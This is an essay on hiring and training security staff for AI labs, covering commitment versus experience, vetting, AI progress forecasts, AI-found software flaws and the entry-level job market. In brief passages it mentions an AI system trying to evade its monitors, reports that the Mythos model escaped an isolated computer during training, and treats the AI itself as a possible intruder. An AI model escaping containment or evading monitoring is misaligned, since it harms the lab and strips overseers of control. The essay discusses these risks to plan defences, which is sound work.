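Willingness to accept lower pay matters mostly outside the labs. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, describes AI safety organisations with fewer than 50 staff that can't match the salaries of big technology companies and so look for people who want more than money. The gap isn't always large. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has advertised a security post in San Francisco at $214,000 to $280,000, not far below what Anthropic offers an insider-risk investigator. Taking a large pay cut to join a charity shows that someone cares about something besides money, but the labs lose this signal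 because joining one for $400,000 involves little sacrifice.

The right experience can supply much of the right threat model. As Bloomfield pointed out, many companies explicitly don't try to defend against states, so someone who has spent twenty years in retail security may never have had to. A veteran of an intelligence agency has probably focused almost entirely on state attackers, and is used to considering harm to a whole country rather than to one employer. They would be unlikely to suggest insurance first. They would still need a briefing on less familiar threats, such as an AI system that tries to evade the people monitoring it.

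Commitment may give people a reason to stay, which a briefing can't. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that people who don't care strongly about the mission may be less likely to remain in the field after a fellowship. This is plausible, but the review has no figures to support it. Commitment can also make people leave an employer without leaving the field. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024, said that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. A security engineer who came mainly for the salary and the technical problems might have stayed at OpenAI despite the same disagreement.

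### Shared beliefs and secrets

Open Philanthropy was reluctant to give a stranger access to its grantees' secrets, and most employers would sympathise. Appearing to share the community's worries is weak evidence that a stranger can be trusted, because beliefs are easy to imitate. BlueDot Impact says that AI safety organisations view its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, but a spy could finish the course in a week. The hackers who posed as AI insiders to steal policy experts' logins had already used familiarity to get people to lower their guard.

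Sincere belief in the mission doesn't settle whether a lab can trust someone with sensitive information either. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three researchers for mishandling such information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). All three had publicly expressed concern about the risks of AI. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", and that the researchers had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

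The three weren't security staff, and it is unclear from the dispute who behaved badly. Even so, the case illustrates why concern about AI risk is poor evidence that someone will follow a company's rules on secrecy. People who care mainly about the mission will judge the rules against it, and may sometimes decide that an outsider ought to know. Many people in AI safety would want an employee to tell outsiders if a lab were hiding a serious danger, but a lab choosing who may handle its model weights wants someone who won't make that decision alone.

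Strong convictions can lead people to spy on their employer as well as to serve it loyally. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years because she opposed American policy, and took hardly any money. She held a high-level clearance, so official vetting can fail too, but it at least examines debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, which are more direct evidence of whether someone might be open to pressure than their opinion of AI is.

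A personal recommendation is better evidence of discretion than shared beliefs are, because it can come from someone who has watched the candidate handle confidential results for six months. The hiring managers interviewed for MATS Research relied heavily on recommendations, but mostly to find out whether people could do good research without supervision, which doesn't show whether they can keep secrets. Relying on recommendations also favours people who already know the right colleagues, which excludes most of the security profession.

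A lab can rely less on its employees' character by requiring two people to approve any copying of the model weights and keeping a record that neither can erase. A single dishonest employee can then do much less damage. Designing such a system depends much more on experience than on commitment.

### What hiring managers ask for

BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers at AI safety organisations doing technical research, policy and communications. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could both lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A strong record outside AI safety was enough if the candidate could explain in their own terms why the work mattered and, ideally, had made career choices that reflected it.

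BlueDot's sample profiles describe engineers, research leads, communications leads and policy leads, but no security staff. BlueDot also recommends its own course to people who lack context, so it benefits if employers value what the course teaches. The hiring managers' wish for both qualities still makes sense. Junior staff can work from someone else's priorities, but a head of security has to set them, and often nobody else in the organisation can tell whether those priorities are wrong.

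Commitment, in the sense of worrying about the right threats, is therefore worth most in senior posts, which the community's younger members can't yet fill. They can fill junior posts, but there a supervisor can provide most of it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from anecdotes, that employers filling senior operations jobs mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". It adds that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the community, whereas programme managers tend to need more context. Security includes both kinds of work. Checking the firmware on two hundred machines is more like accounting, while deciding what researchers may tell outsiders requires knowing how the research could be misused.

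80,000 Hours' 2026 guide includes concern about catastrophic risk as just one item in a short list of things that help, alongside being able to work in the US and get a security clearance. The guide also says readers can do the job and stop thinking about it when they go home.

Employers that want commitment have trouble detecting it. The safety team at Google DeepMind finds it especially hard to judge from a CV, and encourages applicants to write a blunt paragraph on why they want to work there. That may work for a researcher who has been reading about AI risk for years, but a hardware engineer who became worried last month may be just as sincere and write a much worse paragraph.

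### What experienced people meet when they apply

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had made serious efforts to do the same, along with 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move. If commitment is measured by willingness to accept lower pay, they were more committed than many people who already work at the labs.

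The professionals found the hiring slow. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to keep trying.

Employers also seemed to measure familiarity with the community. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested which events and programmes candidates had taken part in and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which of their achievements would count. One recruitment specialist had to screen people for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", with no agreed definition of any of them, although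 someone with fifteen years in counterintelligence has probably avoided having an online presence.

In an earlier round of interviews, the same pair heard employers disagree about what to look for. Some put commitment first because a committed person can learn the context later. Others put competence first because anyone who applies at those salaries has already shown some commitment. Employers may also mistake ignorance of the community's ideas for lack of concern, although ignorance is much easier to fix. Nobody had tested whether committed people who lacked context did better once hired than competent people who lacked commitment.

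The study probably exaggerates how hard it is to enter the field. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the pair's first article, which described the difficulty outsiders faced, so people who had moved easily had less reason to reply. Employers also had some reason to be cautious. One received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

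The study also wasn't about security, where some of these obstacles should be lower. A lab's security managers can recognise a good incident responder's CV, and they can test a hardware engineer by handing over a circuit board. Labs also recruit from the intelligence services, which suggests that they can judge a government career. In AI safety more widely, a commenter with over twenty years in public health had repeatedly heard that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound. That complaint seems less likely in security, because guarding model weights requires following strict rules.

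The obstacles are probably greatest at small organisations with no security staff, where interviewers can judge a candidate's views on AI much better than their security skills. These are also the employers for which the 2019 argument for motivated newcomers was strongest. If they reject experienced people for not knowing the vocabulary, they will partly cause the shortage of committed experts that they see. Getting an adviser to read security CVs and sit in on interviews would be far easier than waiting for a 22-year-old to gain ten years' experience.

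Experienced people also need money and time to make the move. Chaver directs those without a job offer or a specific project to Coefficient Giving's career transition funding, and the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* lets them try the work part-time. Three of the 18 professionals had received transition grants or paid fellowships. One professional who got into the field thought the grants were a good idea in principle but found them opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

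## Whether AI progress leaves time for the long route

An experienced professional with savings or a grant can move into AI security within months, but a beginner needs years. The case for training beginners therefore depends on what AI systems will be able to do by the time those beginners finish.

### Three starting dates

The table shows when people would be ready on three routes. Clinton's 18-month conversion was for strong software engineers, and a new graduate would first need about three years of engineering. OpenAI wants at least ten years in security from the person who leads its detection and response. The starting dates are the month Zabel and Muehlhauser published their post, the month 80,000 Hours made security a priority path, and December 2026.

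| Start | 18-month conversion | Three years of engineering, then the conversion | Ten years in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | December 2020 | December 2023 | June 2029 |
| April 2023 | October 2024 | October 2027 | April 2033 |
| December 2026 | June 2028 | June 2031 | December 2036 |

The first two routes lead to competent work on a security team, and only the third makes someone a plausible leader.

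Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. Patel shortened his forecast because of this year's rapid progress in mathematics, and some of that progress came after the panel answered in April and May.

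If Patel is right that AI will overtake human security experts at the end of 2030, the 2019 advice was well timed. A graduate who took it would have been ready in December 2023, two months before Ladish reported that Anthropic's security team was about to double. That graduate would have seven years of useful work. A graduate who takes the same advice now would be ready six months too late, while a software engineer who switches to security now would get two and a half years of useful work. If the panel's date is right instead, even today's graduate would have more than eighteen years in the job.

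People who started from scratch in April 2023 should be ready in October 2027. If the short forecast is right, they would then have about three years to work, during which model weights will probably be more tempting to thieves than ever. They have good reason to finish their training, even if they wouldn't start it today.

Neither date is a strict deadline. A lab may still want people to approve important decisions after AI matches the best experts, but it will probably choose people with more than four and a half years of experience. The job may also change well before then. 80,000 Hours warns that some work in AI security won't stay useful for long, and finding software flaws by hand may be the first skill to lose its value.

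### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Progress now depends on how quickly people can check, report and fix the flaws.

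Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 20 to 30 security bug fixes a month in the Firefox browser during 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos found 271 of the April bugs for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. One flaw that AI found had been in the code for twenty years.

Older models had mostly given Mozilla plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist, and engineers took a long time to disprove them. In the new system, the model writes and runs a test to trigger each possible flaw, and discards any that the test doesn't trigger. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

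Large companies seem to have kept up. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared American technology firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. The American firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no sign that attackers had exploited the additional flaws.

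Volunteers who maintain free software have had more trouble. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Many of the reports were recent then, but the backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and the ledger probably misses some fixes. But between September and November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

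AI can write repairs too, though less reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to patch six complex flaws and rarely got a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before. Some patches blocked one way of exploiting a flaw and missed another. The six cases were hard, and newer models may do better, since the work began in May 2026.

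Someone also has to decide which flaws to fix first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers had rated. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. A team that trusted the model's ratings would have almost no way to prioritize.

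Fixing everything at once is also risky. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. It also describes a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations, which hurried patching may have caused.

For now, even an AI lab with some of the best tools available still needs plenty of engineers to secure its own systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which the company mobilised more than 250 people to find, check and fix flaws in its systems using its latest models. OpenAI is building an automated operation to do this continuously, so later rounds may need fewer people.

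All this makes the skill of finding flaws less scarce and the skill of changing a large system without breaking it more valuable. Good design also saves work. After outside researchers sent Mozilla several clever attacks of one type, its engineers made a single change to the browser's structure. The AI later tried that type of attack many times and failed, according to Mozilla's logs.

A beginner who planned to spend years learning to attack software therefore has reason to reconsider. American job adverts for penetration testers fell by 27% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while those for security architects rose by 14%, according to CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). One quarter's change could easily be noise, but its direction fits Mozilla's experience.

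### Decisions, hardware and people

In the hypothetical theft described earlier, an AI system could have made the junior analyst's first checks in seconds. If it also had authority to cut the connection, it could have done so by 2.11, when the intruder had copied about 6 gigabytes. By the time the human commander acted at 2.52, the intruder had copied about 250 gigabytes.

A lab might well give an AI system that authority, because a mistaken cut does little lasting damage. Letting the AI shut down the whole computing cluster would be riskier, since an intruder who knew it could do that might set off false alarms to halt the lab's training without stealing anything.

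Most organisations still leave the final decision to people. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Barracuda in which 69% of respondents combined AI or automation with human investigation and decisions during incidents. They have reason to be careful. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI, and 89% had seen its recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. Half said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when that happens. Leaving the decision to people is partly a choice about responsibility, and organisations could change it as AI improves or as attacks become too fast for people to follow.

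Hardware security will probably need people for longer. AI can compare the firmware of two hundred machines with the signed versions, but somebody has to open a suspect server, look for a chip that shouldn't be there and find out who handled the machine in the warehouse. The Forecasting Research Institute's question excluded occupations that are mainly physical, so the panel's date doesn't cover this part of the job.

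AI can also search an employee's downloads for anything unusual. But an engineer under threat from a foreign government might not confide in their employer's AI system, and an innocent employee would want a person to be accountable for a false accusation.

Labs have another reason to keep human experts, because the AI itself may be the intruder, a risk that banks mostly don't face. 80,000 Hours notes that Mythos escaped from an isolated computer during its training. A lab that gives its security work to AI needs people who can tell whether the AI has done it honestly and who know enough to catch a mistake that looks like good work.

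The tasks that AI does best are mostly ones a junior could do, while the four jobs that labs find hardest to fill still include a lot of work that AI can't do alone. This makes senior people relatively scarcer, at least until AI gets much better at judgement.

### Two predictions for newcomers

Optimists predict that AI tools will let juniors do more, sooner. Anthropic describes engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos in the evening to find a way to take control of a program remotely, and had a complete, working attack by morning. That would have taken a specialist a few years ago.

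An attack is easy to check, however, because it either works or fails. If an engineer asks an AI tool for a rule on who may read the model weights, the answer looks just as finished, but the engineer can't test it quickly. This may be why the hiring managers interviewed for MATS Research thought AI tools helped senior engineers more.

The gloomier prediction is that AI will take over the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn, such as handling alerts. Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026) reports a claim by the security company Arctic Wolf that its AI agents resolve 60% of customers' investigations with no human involved. If AI handled most alerts, a junior would take longer to do enough useful work to make up for the time colleagues spend on supervision.

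Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, explains why employers might choose AI tools over graduates. An employer loses the salary it invested in a graduate who leaves for better pay, whereas an AI tool may repay its cost immediately. But managers already struggle to find people with about five years' experience, and Ross asks where such people will come from in five years if nobody hires beginners. Each employer saves money by leaving the training to others, but if they all do this, they may all be short of staff later.

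Juniors could instead learn by checking the AI's work, but they would need to understand it first. Markovic (2026), in *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, points out that nobody can check a machine's reasoning about recorded network traffic without knowing how to read the recording. An employer could give trainees a hundred old alerts and have them judge each one before seeing the AI's answer. That would teach them something, though a senior colleague would have to explain the cases that both the trainee and the AI got wrong.

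### Entry-level hiring in 2025 and 2026

Security professionals are divided over whether AI will reduce the need for junior staff. Of the 436 that ISC2 (2025) surveyed in May 2025, 52% thought AI security tools would reduce the need for entry-level staff, while 31% thought the tools would create new kinds of junior jobs or increase demand. In ISC2's survey of AI users a year later, 56% said AI had already reduced the need for entry-level roles and 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so some respondents must have said both. ISC2 asked different groups different questions in the two surveys, so the figures don't show a trend.

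Surveys differ widely on how many organisations have cut jobs because of AI. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), which summarises a survey of 947 managers and recruiters, reports that 16% of organisations said AI had reduced headcount. Where roles had changed, security analysts were the most likely to have lost posts (32%), and incident responders were also affected (22%). In Barracuda's later survey of 2,000 decision-makers, 56% reported AI-linked cuts, split evenly between entry-level and higher posts. In Australia the cuts were more often at entry level (45% of firms) than in senior roles (33%). Cuts may have become much more common during 2026, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of company.

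Job adverts are less subjective evidence. Research that Markovic describes found that, in the G7 countries, the number of adverts with "senior" in the title grew by 65% in the six months to March 2026, while the number with "junior" grew by 5.9%. But only 6.7% of adverts have "senior" in the title and 0.7% have "junior", so these figures are weak evidence about most jobs.

CyberSN counted 235,786 US cybersecurity job adverts from January to September 2026 and classed 9.5% of them as entry level. The total was 26% lower than in the same months of 2025, but 2025 was an unusually busy year, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports an especially large drop in leadership posts, so the fall has affected senior people too.

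Employers nevertheless find senior people much harder to hire. In the SANS Institute survey, 27% of respondents named experts with at least 15 years' experience as the hardest to recruit, and only 4% named entry-level staff. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer. In a much larger survey of 16,029 professionals (ISC2, 2025), respondents were more concerned about missing skills than about staff numbers, and 73% expected AI to create a need for more specialised skills.

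The fastest route seems to be for an employer to retrain a software engineer, but this may be getting rarer. The professional body ISACA (2025) found that 29% of enterprises trained staff from other fields to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier. Yet 46% of its respondents said that more than half of their current security staff had come from outside the field.

Judging by these figures, beginners probably face a harder market than they did two years ago, partly because of AI. It is unclear how much AI contributed, because security budgets have also been tight. A third of the people in ISC2's large survey said their organisation couldn't afford enough staff. None of the surveys looked at AI labs separately.

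### Training as a hedge

People who favour the long route can reply that nobody knows which forecast is right. If progress is slow, the field will need senior people in 2036, and newcomers would have to start about now to have ten years' experience by then. Training some of them is a hedge that can make sense even if slow progress is unlikely.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If Patel's date and the panel's date are equally likely, a graduate who starts now can expect about nine years of useful work on average, with none if Patel is right and more than eighteen if the panel is. A software engineer who switches to security now can expect about twelve, which is a modest difference for a career choice.

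Those years aren't equally valuable, though. If AI progresses quickly, the next few years are the labs' most dangerous, and only people who are nearly ready can help. If it progresses slowly, the rest of the security profession also has time to produce senior people, whom the labs can hire. The hedge therefore helps when the community's own trainees are easiest to replace.

That would change if employers everywhere stopped hiring beginners, as Ross fears. The whole profession might then be short of experienced people in the 2030s, and someone who had managed to train anyway would be very valuable. But the same cuts would make it harder to find anywhere to train.

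Training newcomers as a hedge takes the least time from the labs' senior engineers if a bank or a cloud company does the training. The labs need those engineers to protect model weights now. Newcomers can also reduce the risk of being ready too late by doing narrow research, since a beginner who follows 80,000 Hours' advice to start at once might produce something useful before 2030.

A graduate can start the long route without relying on one forecast, because the first three years are ordinary software engineering, which is useful in many other jobs. Someone who starts in December 2026 would reach the 18-month security conversion in December 2029, and by then it should be much clearer whether Patel was right.
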